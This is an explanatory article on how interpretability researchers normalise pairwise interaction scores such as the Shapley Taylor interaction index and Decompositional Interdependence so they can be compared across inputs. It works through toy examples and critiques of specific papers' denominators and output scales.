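# Normalising interaction scores so that they can be compared across inputs to a neural network

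## What an interaction score measures and why its raw size varies between inputs

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two features on a neural network's output departs from the sum of their separate effects. A feature is any unit whose effect a researcher wants to know, such as a token (a word or piece of a word), a stretch of audio, a pixel, or a component inside the network. The scores come from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and help answer questions such as whether a language model handles an idiom as a unit, or whether a sentiment classifier connects "not" with the adjective that follows it.

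Such questions usually concern language in general rather than one sentence, so researchers compute scores for many pairs in many inputs, pool them, and report an average or a correlation. Pooling is valid only if a score of 0.3 means the same amount of interaction wherever it occurs. Raw scores don't meet this condition, because their size also depends on the size of the network's output, the number of other features in the input, and how the researcher removed features to take the measurement. Normalisation is an attempt to remove these influences, usually by dividing each raw score by another quantity.

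### Features, ablation and the value function

Researchers measure what a feature contributes by removing it and recording how the output changes, which they call ablation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing explanation methods based on this principle and describes each by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. All three choices affect the raw size of an interaction score.

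Most networks cannot accept an input with a feature missing, so researchers remove a feature by putting a stand-in in its place. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replaced words with a vector of zeros, and columns in a table of house prices with their averages. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, studied language and speech models and replaced stretches of audio with silence. An earlier version of that work, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), replaced words with the padding token, a filler normally used to bring short texts up to a common length.

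Once the stand-in is fixed, the value function v(S) gives the network's output when the features in a selection S stay and stand-ins replace the rest. If N is the set of all features in the input, v(N) is the output for the untouched input, and v(∅) is the output when stand-ins replace every feature. The output may be one number, such as a sentiment score, or a vector, such as a language model's scores for every possible next word. A sentence of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ possible selections, about a million, and each requires its own run of the network.

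### The second difference

Suppose a language model is given the unfinished sentence "The exam was a piece of cake, so everyone", and let v, for now, be the score it gives to "passed" as the next word. In this invented example, v is 6 when no words are replaced, 4 when a stand-in replaces "piece" (A), 3 when a stand-in replaces "cake" (B), and 2 when stand-ins replace both.

Removing "piece" costs 2 points and removing "cake" costs 3. If the effects simply added, removing both would cost 5 and leave a score of 1. The score that remains is 2, so the sum of the separate effects misses the joint effect by 1. One formula does this bookkeeping:

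$$v(N) - v(N \setminus A) - v(N \setminus B) + v(N \setminus AB) = 6 - 4 - 3 + 2 = 1$$

This quantity is called the second difference because it is a difference between two differences. "Cake" adds 6 − 3 = 3 points when "piece" is present and 4 − 2 = 2 points when it is absent, so the second difference is 3 − 2 = 1. It is zero whenever the presence of one word doesn't change how many points the other adds.

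In *shapiq*, which describes a software package for computing interaction scores, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues interpret a positive score as synergy, a negative one as redundancy and zero as additive independence. This interpretation needs some care when features lower the output, because redundant features can then have a positive interaction. In the house-price model of Dhamdhere and colleagues, the influential features of a cheaper-than-average house had negative separate effects but positive pairwise interactions. They interpreted such pairs as substitutes, probably because the features were correlated and so carried some of the same information about the low price.

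### Averaging over contexts

The calculation above removed two words from an otherwise intact sentence, but the result can depend on the context, meaning which other words are present. For example, a network might output 1 when "piece", "of" and "cake" are all present and 0 otherwise. The second difference for "piece" and "cake" is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 with "of" present and 0 without it. Neither value is obviously the interaction between the two words, so the standard scores average over all contexts.

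Let n be the number of features, T a set of features other than A and B, and t the size of T. The second difference in context T is

$$\delta_{AB}(T) = v(T \cup AB) - v(T \cup A) - v(T \cup B) + v(T)$$

The pairwise Shapley interaction index and the Shapley Taylor interaction index (STII) are both weighted averages of this quantity:

$$\text{Shapley interaction index} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus AB} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\delta_{AB}(T)$$

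$$\text{STII} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus AB} \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{t}}\;\delta_{AB}(T)$$

The STII and the Shapley interaction index both extend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the weights in each index in terms of shuffling. To compute the STII, one shuffles the features, takes those that come before both A and B as the context, computes the second difference in that context, and averages over all shuffles. For the Shapley interaction index, one first joins A and B into a single unit, shuffles it with the other features, and uses the features that come before it as the context.

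The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single item in a random ordering of the features. The pair is equally likely to land in any of n − 1 places, so each context size, from none to all of the other features, gets the same total weight, 1/(n − 1). The STII places the two features separately, and its context is the set of features that come before both. The two seldom both land near the end, so the STII favours small contexts. Contexts of size t get a total weight of 2(n − 1 − t)/(n(n − 1)). For a sentence of 20 tokens, the empty context gets 10 per cent of the weight in the STII and the complete context about 0.5 per cent, while each gets about 5.3 per cent in the Shapley interaction index. The average context behind an STII score for such a sentence contains 6 of the 18 other tokens, so the score mostly reflects how the network responds to sentences with many words already missing,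 rather than to the removal of two words from a complete sentence.

Both sets of weights sum to one, but the two averages can still differ considerably. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues note the same property of the weights for a wider family of indices in *SHAP-IQ*. In the three-word idiom, the STII puts a weight of 2/3 on the context without "of" and 1/3 on the context with it, which gives 1/3. The Shapley interaction index weights them equally and gives 1/2. The gap is larger for a majority vote, a case that Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss. Suppose there are three features and the output is 1 when at least two are present and 0 otherwise. The second difference of any pair is then +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair and the STII is 1/3.

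The choice between them depends on which property a researcher wants to keep. The STII satisfies efficiency, meaning that the scores for all pairs, together with the effect of adding each feature alone to the empty input, sum to v(N) − v(∅). *Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes a further index, also points out that the Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. In the three-word idiom, the Shapley interaction index gives pair scores that sum to 3/2 although the output changes by only 1, and Dhamdhere and colleagues object that it inflates interactions. However, its score for a pair has a simple meaning, which is the change in A's Shapley value when B goes from always absent to always present. Efficiency is more appealing for work that compares sizes, because it ties the scores of one input to a total that anyone can check.

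### From a vector to one number

A language model usually outputs several numbers, one for each candidate next word. Suppose a second candidate, "finished", scores 8 with both A and B present, 6 without A, 5 without B and 4 without either. Combined with the first candidate's scores, the outputs are (6, 8), (4, 6), (3, 5) and (2, 4), in the same order. The second difference, calculated separately for each coordinate, is (1, 1).

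Singhvi and colleagues turn such a vector into a score by computing the index for each coordinate and taking the norm of the resulting vector. The norm is the vector's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, which here is √2, or about 1.41. They also divide by the norm of the output for the whole sequence.

Taking a norm changes what the score measures, even before any division. It discards signs, so (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) all have a norm of 1.41, and the score no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy. The result also depends on whether the norm is taken before or after averaging over contexts. If the second difference is (1, 1) in one context and (−1, −1) in another of equal weight, averaging first gives 0, whereas averaging the two norms gives 1.41. Singhvi and colleagues average first, so opposite interactions in different contexts can cancel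 out of their scores. Many small entries can also add up to a large norm. A second difference of 0.01 for each of 50,000 words in a vocabulary has a norm of about 2.24, more than the 1.41 above, although no single word's score has moved noticeably.

### Why raw scores differ for reasons other than interaction

Multiplying every output in the example by 5 turns the four vectors into (30, 40), (20, 30), (15, 25) and (10, 20). The second difference becomes (5, 5), and the score rises from 1.41 to 7.07. The relation between the two words has not changed, because each ablated output is in the same proportion to the full output as before. The score grows because of the linearity axiom, one of the conditions from which Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the STII. This axiom requires that multiplying the output by a constant multiplies every score by the same constant. Dividing the score by the norm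 of the full output, which is 10 in the original and 50 in the scaled copy, gives 0.141 in both cases.

An interaction score has the same units as the model's output. The shapiq introduction *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?* uses the example of California house prices, where longitude and latitude matter mainly in combination because it takes both to locate San Francisco. Their interaction is measured in dollars. If the same model stated its predictions in thousands of dollars, the interaction score would be a thousand times smaller, but the difference would be meaningless. It is less clear whether to disregard differences in scale when one network gives large outputs for some sentences and small ones for others, and no formula can settle this. A researcher who cares about absolute effects may want to count the larger interaction as larger, while one who wants to know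 how much of the output depends on combinations will want to remove the scale.

The network's confidence also affects the score's raw size, most clearly when the measured output is a probability, because an answer already at 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01.

Scores also depend on how many other features take part in the interaction. For example, one network might output 1 only when all three words of "piece of cake" are present, and another only when all five words of "once in a blue moon" are present, with both outputting 0 otherwise. Dhamdhere and colleagues work out the general case. The STII divides the output of 1 equally among the pairs of words in the idiom, giving each pair 1/3 for three words and 1/10 for five. The Shapley interaction index gives 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. The scores differ even though both networks treat their idiom as an unbreakable unit, and dividing by the size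 of the output does not remove the difference because both outputs are 1.

For a pure combination of this kind, the proof in the same paper shows that a pair's score depends only on the number of words in the combination, so adding words that have no effect to the sentence does not change it. In a trained network, though, most tokens probably have some effect, and efficiency then requires a fixed total to be divided among more pairs as the sentence gets longer. A sentence of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and one of 50 tokens has 1,225. Singhvi and colleagues cut sentences off at 50 tokens in the 2024 version and at 20 in the published one. They did not pad shorter sentences in either version, so the number of features also varies within each study. Sometimes the analyst sets the number of features directly. Because exact computation needs a run for every selection of features, Dhamdhere and colleagues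 first used another method to pick a small set of influential words, then computed interactions only among those.

The stand-in can also change the raw size of the score, because it enters every term of the second difference except v(N). It determines v(∅), the network's output when the whole input consists of stand-ins. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), a paper on scoring single words, reports this output for a language model. At a maximum length of 25 tokens, the output is 0.05 if all of them are mask tokens and 0.80 if all of them are padding tokens. At greater lengths, it stays below 0.1 with mask tokens, while with padding tokens it never drops below 0.69 and is 1.12 at a length of 100.

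For an input of 25 tokens with a full output of 3, the total change in output split among the scores is 2.95 if mask tokens replace the input tokens and 2.20, about a quarter less, if padding tokens do. Even with the same type of replacement token, inputs are not equivalent, because the output when every token is replaced varies with input length. With mask tokens, it falls from 1.36 at length 1 to 0.48 at length 10.

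Researchers disagree about which value best represents a missing input. Zeros and averages can themselves carry information, such as a black or grey dot in a photograph. For that reason, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the ablated word, such as "green" in "He is a green hand", with a mask token, and claims that this introduces no artefacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this is true for every model. The model in that paper learned by predicting masked tokens at every position, so the mask came to represent missing information. Autoregressive models, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it, have no such stand-in, and the paper says they never learned to treat zeros or padding tokens as an absence. The argument is persuasive, and it applies to the padding tokens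 that Singhvi and colleagues used on GPT-2, an autoregressive model. Their scores on GPT-2 therefore partly measure how it responds to strange tokens in the middle of a sentence.

The choice of stand-in affects pairwise scores more than scores for single features. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which approximates Shapley scores for networks that take graphs as input, explains why with an argument about approximation error. The effect of one feature is the difference between two outputs, while a second difference combines four, so if each output can be off by up to ε, the errors can reach 2ε and 4ε respectively. The same arithmetic applies when the stand-in changes. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) offers a partial remedy for a related score computed from the network's gradients, which is to average over many stand-in inputs drawn from the training data. No single odd choice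 then decides the result, although the average still depends on which data one draws from.

### A pooled trend that reverses

Differences in scale would do little harm beyond adding noise if they were unrelated to the question under study. But they may be related to it when a researcher asks whether words that are close in the grammar of a sentence interact more strongly. Singhvi and colleagues investigated this using syntactic distance, the number of links between two words in the sentence's dependency tree. They gathered pairs from the whole dataset that had the same positional distances and computed a rank correlation, which is +1 when two quantities put the pairs in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders.

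Here are two invented sentences. Sentence X has an output norm of 2 and sentence Y an output norm of 20.

| Sentence | Syntactic distance | Raw score | Raw score ÷ output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| X | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Y | 3 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Y | 4 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

Within each sentence, the closer pair has the higher score. Pooling the raw scores across sentences gives a rank correlation with distance of +0.6, because sentence Y has both the longer distances and the larger outputs. This correlation would suggest that distant words interact more. Dividing the scores by the output norms changes it to −1.

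The correlation after normalising depends on Y's norm. The full reversal to −1 needs a norm above 15; with a norm of 8, Y's scores would become 0.375 and 0.25 and the correlation would be 0. The −1 is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the +0.6. Normalising preserves the order of the pairs within each sentence and changes only how X's scores compare with Y's, which depends on the normaliser chosen. The example is a case of Simpson's paradox in which the size of the offset between the groups also depends on the choice of measure.

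### What "comparable" can mean

Papers tend to justify normalising scores by saying that it makes them comparable, but "comparable" can mean several things. Singhvi and colleagues apply a softmax, which turns the network's scores for each word into probabilities, so that interactions can be compared across examples. *TokenSHAP* (2024), a method for scoring single words in a prompt, normalises its final values so that they can be compared across both inputs and models. A rescaling that works for one of these aims may be useless for another.

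The least demanding aim is to rank the pairs within one input, for example to find which two words in a sentence interact most. This needs no normalisation, because the output has the same size for every pair and dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order. Using a different divisor for each pair can do harm, since it may change the order. The ranking still depends on the stand-in and the index, as the majority vote showed.

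Comparing pairs across inputs, which most linguistic questions require, is harder because the scale of the output, the number of interacting features, the floor set by the stand-in and the network's confidence can all differ between inputs. Efficiency only partly solves this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call it completeness and argue that it grounds the meaning of the scores, because each one becomes a stated part of the change from v(∅) to v(N). Janizek and colleagues say that without it the scale of interactions would have no clear interpretation. But the total change depends on the input, so a score of 0.5 can be most of the change in one sentence and a small part of it in another.

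Dhamdhere and colleagues dealt with this by reporting interactions in film reviews as fractions of the total change, such as 0.778 for a negation in a review with the words "won't be disappointed". Such a fraction can exceed 1. In a film review that Fumagalli and colleagues analyse, one interaction among the words "never", "forgot" and "this" scores 1.993, about twice the model's whole output of 0.990, and other terms with the opposite sign offset the excess.

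The most ambitious aim is to compare whole models. Singhvi and colleagues found much higher scores at short distances in GPT-2 than in BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and took this as a sign that BERT combines words more linearly. That conclusion holds only if the stand-in is about equally unusual as an input to both networks and their outputs are similar in scale and number of coordinates, or if the normaliser corrects for the differences.

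Janizek and colleagues computed interactions for the sentence "this movie was not bad" in two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer, rated the sentence positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, while a small convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6 per cent. The colour scale for the interactions runs to about 0.4 in either direction for DistilBERT and to about 0.0015 for the convolutional network, a factor of more than 250. Confidence does not explain the gap, since it is nearly the same in both models. The convolutional network may add up its words almost independently, or the output being explained may change less between the empty input and the full one. Distinguishing these explanations would require the total change in output for each model, which the colour scales do not show.

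## Dividing by the norm of the output

The simplest correction for differences in output size is to divide each interaction by the length of an output vector. Singhvi and colleagues adapted this step from a 2020 measure for LSTMs, an older kind of language model. The earlier measure divided by the contribution of the two words under study, whereas theirs divides by the output for the whole sentence. This change can reverse the ranking of word pairs.

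### Contextual decomposition

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a vector, the hidden state, from which it predicts the next word. Gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, control how much of its memory the network keeps and how much new content it adds. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, devised contextual decomposition to find out how much of the hidden state comes from a chosen phrase. The method splits the hidden state into two parts:

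$$h = \beta + \gamma$$

Here β is what the phrase contributes by itself, and γ is everything that at least partly involves other words. The method runs the whole sentence through the network as usual and tracks where each quantity came from, so it needs no stand-in for missing words.

Words mix inside an LSTM in two ways, and the method treats them differently. The first is through curved functions such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When tanh acts on a sum of terms from different words, each term receives the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the terms could enter the sum. This is a small Shapley calculation. For two terms the share of the first is

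$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both terms are 1, tanh of their sum is 0.964 and each receives 0.482.

The second way is multiplication, since the network multiplies its gates by the content they control. Suppose that "piece" contributes 0.2 to a gate and 0.5 to the content behind it, while "cake" contributes 0.4 and 0.3. The product is (0.2 + 0.4) × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.48. β is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 if the chosen phrase is "piece", 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if it is "cake", and 0.48 if it contains both words. The single-word values add up to 0.22, and the remaining 0.26 comes from the cross-terms, which multiply one word's share of the gate by the other word's share of the content. Murdoch and colleagues interpret such terms as interactions.

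They used this subtraction to study negation. They subtracted the scores of the negation term and the phrase it negates from the score of the whole phrase, such as "isn't very interesting". They plotted the result, without dividing it by anything, against the interactions in all phrases of fewer than five words, which shows whether a negation is large for that network.

### Decompositional Interdependence

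Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, extended the subtraction to any two words or groups of words and added a denominator. They named the result Decompositional Interdependence (DI):

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h(A \cup B) - h(A) - h(B) \rVert}{\lVert h(A \cup B) \rVert}$$

In this formula, h(A) is the part of the hidden state that contextual decomposition attributes to A. The toy example gives 0.26 / 0.48, or about 0.54. The stated purpose of the division is to control for the magnitude of the representation. The denominator is the pair's joint contribution, so it excludes whatever the method attributes to the rest of the sentence.

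The numerator has three terms, whereas the second difference has four. The missing term is the contribution of an empty set of words, which contextual decomposition makes zero because it assigns to γ anything that comes only from the network's biases, the constants it adds at each step regardless of the input. The numerator therefore has the form of a second difference, but not the value that ablation would give. For a network that consists of a single tanh with two inputs of 1, setting inputs to zero gives a second difference of 0.964 − 0.762 − 0.762 + 0 = −0.559, because each input adds less when the other is present. Contextual decomposition assigns 0.482 to each input and 0.964 to both together, so DI is 0. The Shapley step divides the effect of the curve between the two inputs before the interaction is computed, and in a case this simple only products can give a DI above zero. A DI of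 0.3 and an ablation score of 0.3 are therefore different quantities, whatever their denominators.

### The norm for the whole sequence

Singhvi and colleagues print this formula for their score, in the same form in the 2024 and 2025 versions of their work:

$$STII_{A,B} = \frac{\lVert \phi(\varnothing) - \phi(A) - \phi(B) + \phi(A,B) \rVert}{\lVert \phi(\varnothing) \rVert}$$

They describe the denominator as the norm of the entire sequence without ablations and call the scaling similar to that of Saphra and Lopez. Both measures do divide the length of an interaction vector by the length of an output vector. But DI divides by the joint contribution of two words, while this score divides by the output for the complete input. In a sentence of 20 tokens, this score's denominator therefore also includes the contributions of the other 18 tokens.

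Saphra and Lopez divide by the norm of a whole output in one place, a footnote on the accuracy of contextual decomposition. They add β and γ, subtract the true logits, and divide the norm of this error by the norm of the logit vector. The result is below 0.00001. This ratio measures how closely the sum of β and γ matches the true logits, and it is not used in DI.

In the later formula, the sensible reading of φ(X) is the output after X is removed, so φ(∅) is the full output, v(N). Equation 1 in the same paper defines φ(A) differently, as a weighted sum of v(S ∪ A) − v(S), the change when A joins a selection S. Under that definition φ(∅) is 0, because every term is v(S) − v(S), and every interaction score has a denominator of zero. This cannot be the intended meaning. According to the text below Equation 1, φ(∅) is close to the sum of the outputs for single features when features do not interact,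 which only makes sense if φ(∅) is the full output. In an appendix to the 2024 version, Singhvi and colleagues also refer to ablating pixels A and B when they discuss the interaction formula.

Under this reading the numerator, taken literally, is one second difference with the rest of the sentence in place. The name of the index and the sampling procedure in the paper indicate an average over contexts instead. If I is the vector of STII values for the pair, one for each coordinate of the output, the intended score is

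$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert I \rVert}{\lVert v(N) \rVert}$$

Equation 1 in the 2025 version probably contains another error, which would mislead anyone implementing the method from the paper. It weights each selection by the number of selections of that size, but an average needs the reciprocal. With 20 tokens, a selection of 9 others would get a weight of 92,378 instead of the correct Shapley weight, 1/(20 × 92,378). The 2024 version has the standard weight for a single feature.

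### What the division removes

Suppose that a second network gives outputs v′(S) = c·v(S) for every selection S, where c is any number except zero. By the linearity axiom of Dhamdhere and colleagues, the interaction vector I of every pair then becomes c times as large, and the score is

$$\frac{\lVert cI \rVert}{\lVert c\,v(N) \rVert} = \frac{|c|\,\lVert I \rVert}{|c|\,\lVert v(N) \rVert} = \frac{\lVert I \rVert}{\lVert v(N) \rVert}$$

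The constant cancels, and the score stays the same. DI has this property too, provided that c multiplies every contribution.

The constant can differ between inputs, which makes the property useful for pooling scores from many sentences. It may be 1 for one sentence and 10 for the next, as long as it is the same for all the ablated versions of one sentence.

Rotating the output vectors also leaves the score unchanged, because a rotation preserves every length, but stretching some coordinates more than others can change it. This affects DI, because the first version of the paper, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), writes the ratio with v, its symbol for logits, and the published version writes it with h, the symbol for hidden states. An LSTM language model obtains its logits by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, which usually stretches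 some directions and shrinks others. Suppose that, measured in hidden states, the interaction is (1, 0) and the joint contribution is (0, 10), so the ratio is 0.1. If the matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the corresponding logit vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 5), and the ratio is 0.4, which is four times as high for the same pair of words in the same network.

The proof also covers only the ideal case in which sentences are scaled copies of each other. A network can produce a larger output for one real sentence than for another without any difference in how their words interact. Dividing by the norm corrects for output size only to the extent that interactions grow in proportion to the output.

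### Rankings within one input

Dividing interaction scores by the norm of the whole output preserves the order of the pairs within an input, because that norm is the same for every pair. Dividing by the norm of each pair's joint contribution can change the order, because that norm varies between pairs. For example, if the output for a sentence has norm 10, pair P has an interaction of 1 and a joint contribution of norm 2, and pair Q has an interaction of 2 and a joint contribution of norm 8, then dividing by the output norm ranks Q above P (0.2 against 0.1), while dividing by the joint contribution's norm ranks P above Q (0.5 against 0.25).

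| Pair | Interaction | Joint contribution | Interaction ÷ whole-output norm | Interaction ÷ joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Q has the stronger interaction under the first rule, but P has the stronger interaction under the second. The order reverses because Q's interaction is only twice as large as P's, while its joint contribution is four times as large.

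Both orders are reasonable. The interaction between the words in Q changes the network's output more, but most of what those words contribute is additive. The words in P contribute little, but half of that contribution depends on their combination. Ranking Q first is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which combinations matter most to a prediction. Ranking P first is more useical for finding phrases with a meaning that their words lack separately, which is why Saphra and Lopez turned to DI. They introduce it by contrasting "slice of cake", which divides into the meanings of its words, with "piece of cake", which does not.

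However, dividing by the joint contribution can give a high score to two words that interact very little, if they also contribute almost nothing. If function words such as "of" and "the" contribute less to the hidden state than nouns and verbs do, DI will tend to favour pairs of function words for that reason alone. Saphra and Lopez plot closed word classes, such as prepositions and determiners, separately from open ones, such as nouns, to control for how predictable the words are. This separation should also reduce any such bias.

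The guarantee about rankings holds only for pairs that share an output vector. Another reason DI fails this condition is that Saphra and Lopez take the hidden state at the later word of each pair, to limit the information lost as the network processes later words. Pairs that end at different words therefore use different hidden states. Even if the divisor were the norm of the full hidden state instead of the joint contribution, it would still vary within the sentence. The divisor would also vary in a study of GPT-2 that pooled predictions from several positions in a sentence, since each prediction is a separate output with its own norm.

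### Denominators near zero

A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, which can easily happen when the output is a single number. A sentiment model might give a score of 0.02 to a review that praises the acting but criticises the plot, and a score of 5 to an enthusiastic one. An interaction of 0.5 is then normalised to 25 for the first review and 0.1 for the second. The first output is small because positive and negative effects cancel, not because the model works on a smaller scale for that review, so dividing by it corrects for a difference in scale that does not exist.

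Vectors with many coordinates are less vulnerable, because all their coordinates would have to be near zero at once. But cancellation remains a problem for DI, since two words can contribute in opposite directions. Suppose the output is one-dimensional, with h(A) = 3, h(B) = −2.9 and h(A ∪ B) = 0.2. The interaction is 0.2 − (3 − 2.9) = 0.1, so DI is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If h(B) is instead +2.9 and h(A ∪ B) is 6.0, the interaction is still 0.1, but DI falls to about 0.017, a thirtieth of the previous value. DI thus tends to make words look more interdependent when their contributions oppose each other than when they reinforce each other. If the contributions cancel exactly and the words do not interact, DI is 0/0, which is undefined.

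Singhvi and colleagues apply a softmax in their text experiments, so their denominator is the norm of a list of probabilities that sum to one. It can never be zero, but it can be small. If the model gives all the probability to one word, the norm is 1. If it divides the probability equally among 100 words, the norm is 0.1, and for 50,000 words it is about 0.0045. An interaction of fixed size would therefore get a score ten times as high when the probability is split among 100 words as when it is all on one. The effect is smaller if the interactions shrink as well, and they often will, because differences between small probabilities are small. The 2024 version reports that interaction scores rise with the model's prediction error and suggests that uncertainty increases non-linear interaction, but some of the increase may come from the smaller denominator.

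A few extreme ratios can dominate an average. Suppose ten inputs each have an interaction of 1, but nine have an output norm of 10 and one has a norm of 0.1. Nine scores are 0.1 and the tenth is 10, so the mean is 1.09, more than ten times the median of 0.1. Dividing the sum of the interactions by the sum of the norms gives 0.11, but this ratio gives more weight to inputs with large outputs, which the division was supposed to prevent. Singhvi and colleagues use rank correlations for syntax, which reduce the effect of an extreme score because it counts only as the highest rank. They use averages for idioms and speech sounds, which extreme scores can still distort.

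One common repair is to add a small constant ε to the denominator. This sets a ceiling on the ratio but gives up exact scale invariance, since multiplying all outputs by c then gives

$$\frac{|c|\,\lVert I \rVert}{|c|\,\lVert v(N) \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

which still depends on c. Excluding inputs whose norm is below, say, 5 per cent of the median norm in the dataset is safer. The threshold then scales with the outputs, and a reader can see how many inputs it removed. Neither Saphra and Lopez nor Singhvi and colleagues describe a minimum norm.

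### Scores above 1

Neither ratio is a percentage, so a score of 0.3 does not mean 30 per cent of the output. Consider a model that classifies statements by their meaning, with an output of +1 for "possible" and −1 for "impossible". For "not impossible" the output is +1. Removing either "not" or "im" gives −1, and removing both gives +1 again. The second difference is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4, and dividing it by the output norm of 1 gives a score of 4.

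The normalised score is at most four if no ablated version of the input has a longer output vector than the full input. Each second difference combines four outputs, so its length is at most the sum of their lengths, which under this condition is at most 4‖v(N)‖. An average of such vectors cannot be longer than that. If some ablated outputs are longer than the full one, the score has no upper limit.

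DI has no upper limit either. If two words contribute 3 each but only 1 together, the interaction is −5 and DI is 5. Saphra and Lopez compare DI to the Information Quality Ratio, which is the information two signals share divided by all the information they carry together. That ratio has a similar form to DI, but it always lies between 0 and 1.

A DI of 1 can have opposite meanings. If two words contribute nothing alone but contribute a vector h together, their DI is 1. Their DI is also 1 if each contributes h alone and they still contribute only h together, because the numerator is then the length of h − h − h = −h. In the first case the words have an effect only in combination, whereas in the second either word could replace the other. The norm in the numerator discards the sign that would distinguish the two cases.

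For the same reason, the scores of different pairs do not add up to a fixed total. Efficiency holds for the interaction vectors but not for their norms. For example, interactions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) sum to zero, but their norms sum to 6.

### A pair that the rest of the sentence makes look weaker

In the "piece of cake" example from the first section, the full output was (6, 8) and the second difference was (1, 1), which gave a score of 0.141. Suppose the sentence contains another word that adds (24, 32) to the output regardless of the other words. The full output becomes (30, 40), with a norm of 50. The new word adds the same amount to all four outputs, so it cancels out of the second difference. "Piece" and "cake" therefore interact exactly as before, but their score falls to 0.028.

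In the first section, multiplying every output by 5 also gave a full output of (30, 40), and the score stayed at 0.141. The norm is therefore the same whether the output grew because everything grew in proportion or because another word added to it. Dividing by the norm correctly removes the effect of proportional scaling, but it creates a spurious difference in the score when the growth came from another word.

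Dividing by the joint contribution avoids this problem. With ablation, the natural counterpart of that denominator is v(N) − v(N without A and B), the effect of removing both words. In the example it is (6, 8) − (2, 4) = (4, 4), and the additional word does not change it. In an actual LSTM, dividing by the joint contribution only partly avoids the problem. Saphra and Lopez warn that changing the words outside the pair may change the contribution that contextual decomposition assigns to the pair, even though such a change should mostly affect the other part of the decomposition.

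### The change from an empty input

A third possible denominator is ‖v(N) − v(∅)‖, the length of the total change from the empty input. The argument for it is based on efficiency, the property that the interactions sum to v(N) − v(∅). Fumagalli and colleagues state this property for interactions of any order. The full output v(N) also includes v(∅), which no word in the input contributed.

The difference is large when a network gives a large output for every input. Suppose the output is (90, 120) for the empty input and (93, 124) for a real sentence. The full output has a norm of 155, but the words of the sentence change the output by only (3, 4), which has a norm of 5. An interaction of norm 2.5 scores 0.016 when divided by the norm of the full output and 0.5 when divided by the norm of the change.

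For the "piece of cake" example, assume the output for the empty input is (3, 4). The three denominators then give the following scores.

| Denominator | Original sentence | All outputs × 5 | Additional word that adds (24, 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output, ‖v(N)‖ | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.028 |
| Effect of removing the pair, ‖v(N) − v(N without A and B)‖ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change from the empty input, ‖v(N) − v(∅)‖ | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.031 |

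All three are unaffected by scale. Dividing by the change from the empty input keeps the order of pairs within an input, as dividing by the whole-output norm does, because each divisor is the same for every pair. But the additional word still distorts the scores almost as much as it does with the whole-output norm, because it increases the change as much as it increases the output.

The total change can also be close to zero when the norm of the whole output is not. If the model predicts much the same next word for a real sentence as for a row of stand-ins, the difference between the two outputs is small, even if their norms are large. Dividing by the total change also makes the score depend more directly on the choice of stand-in. In the 25-token example of the first section, the total change was 2.95 with mask tokens and 2.20 with padding tokens, so an interaction of 1 in both cases would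 score 0.34 with mask tokens and 0.45 with padding tokens.

When the output is one number, dividing by this denominator gives, up to sign, the fraction of the total change that Dhamdhere and colleagues reported for film reviews. Extending it to vectors takes one more run of the network per input, whereas measuring the effect of removing a pair takes one more run for each pair. The extra run per input is worthwhile, compared with using the whole-output norm, wherever v(∅) is large. This denominator also makes the score independent of any constant that the network adds to all its outputs, which matters most when those outputs are logits.

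## Logits, probabilities and log-odds as the measured output

A constant added to every logit changes nothing that a language model predicts. The model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If zᵢ is the logit of word i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 100 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, so the probabilities don't change.

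A researcher can compute second differences from the logits, the probabilities, or another function of either. This choice of scale comes before any division and is itself a normalisation. Dividing by a positive number changes only the size of an interaction, whereas changing the scale can create an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign.

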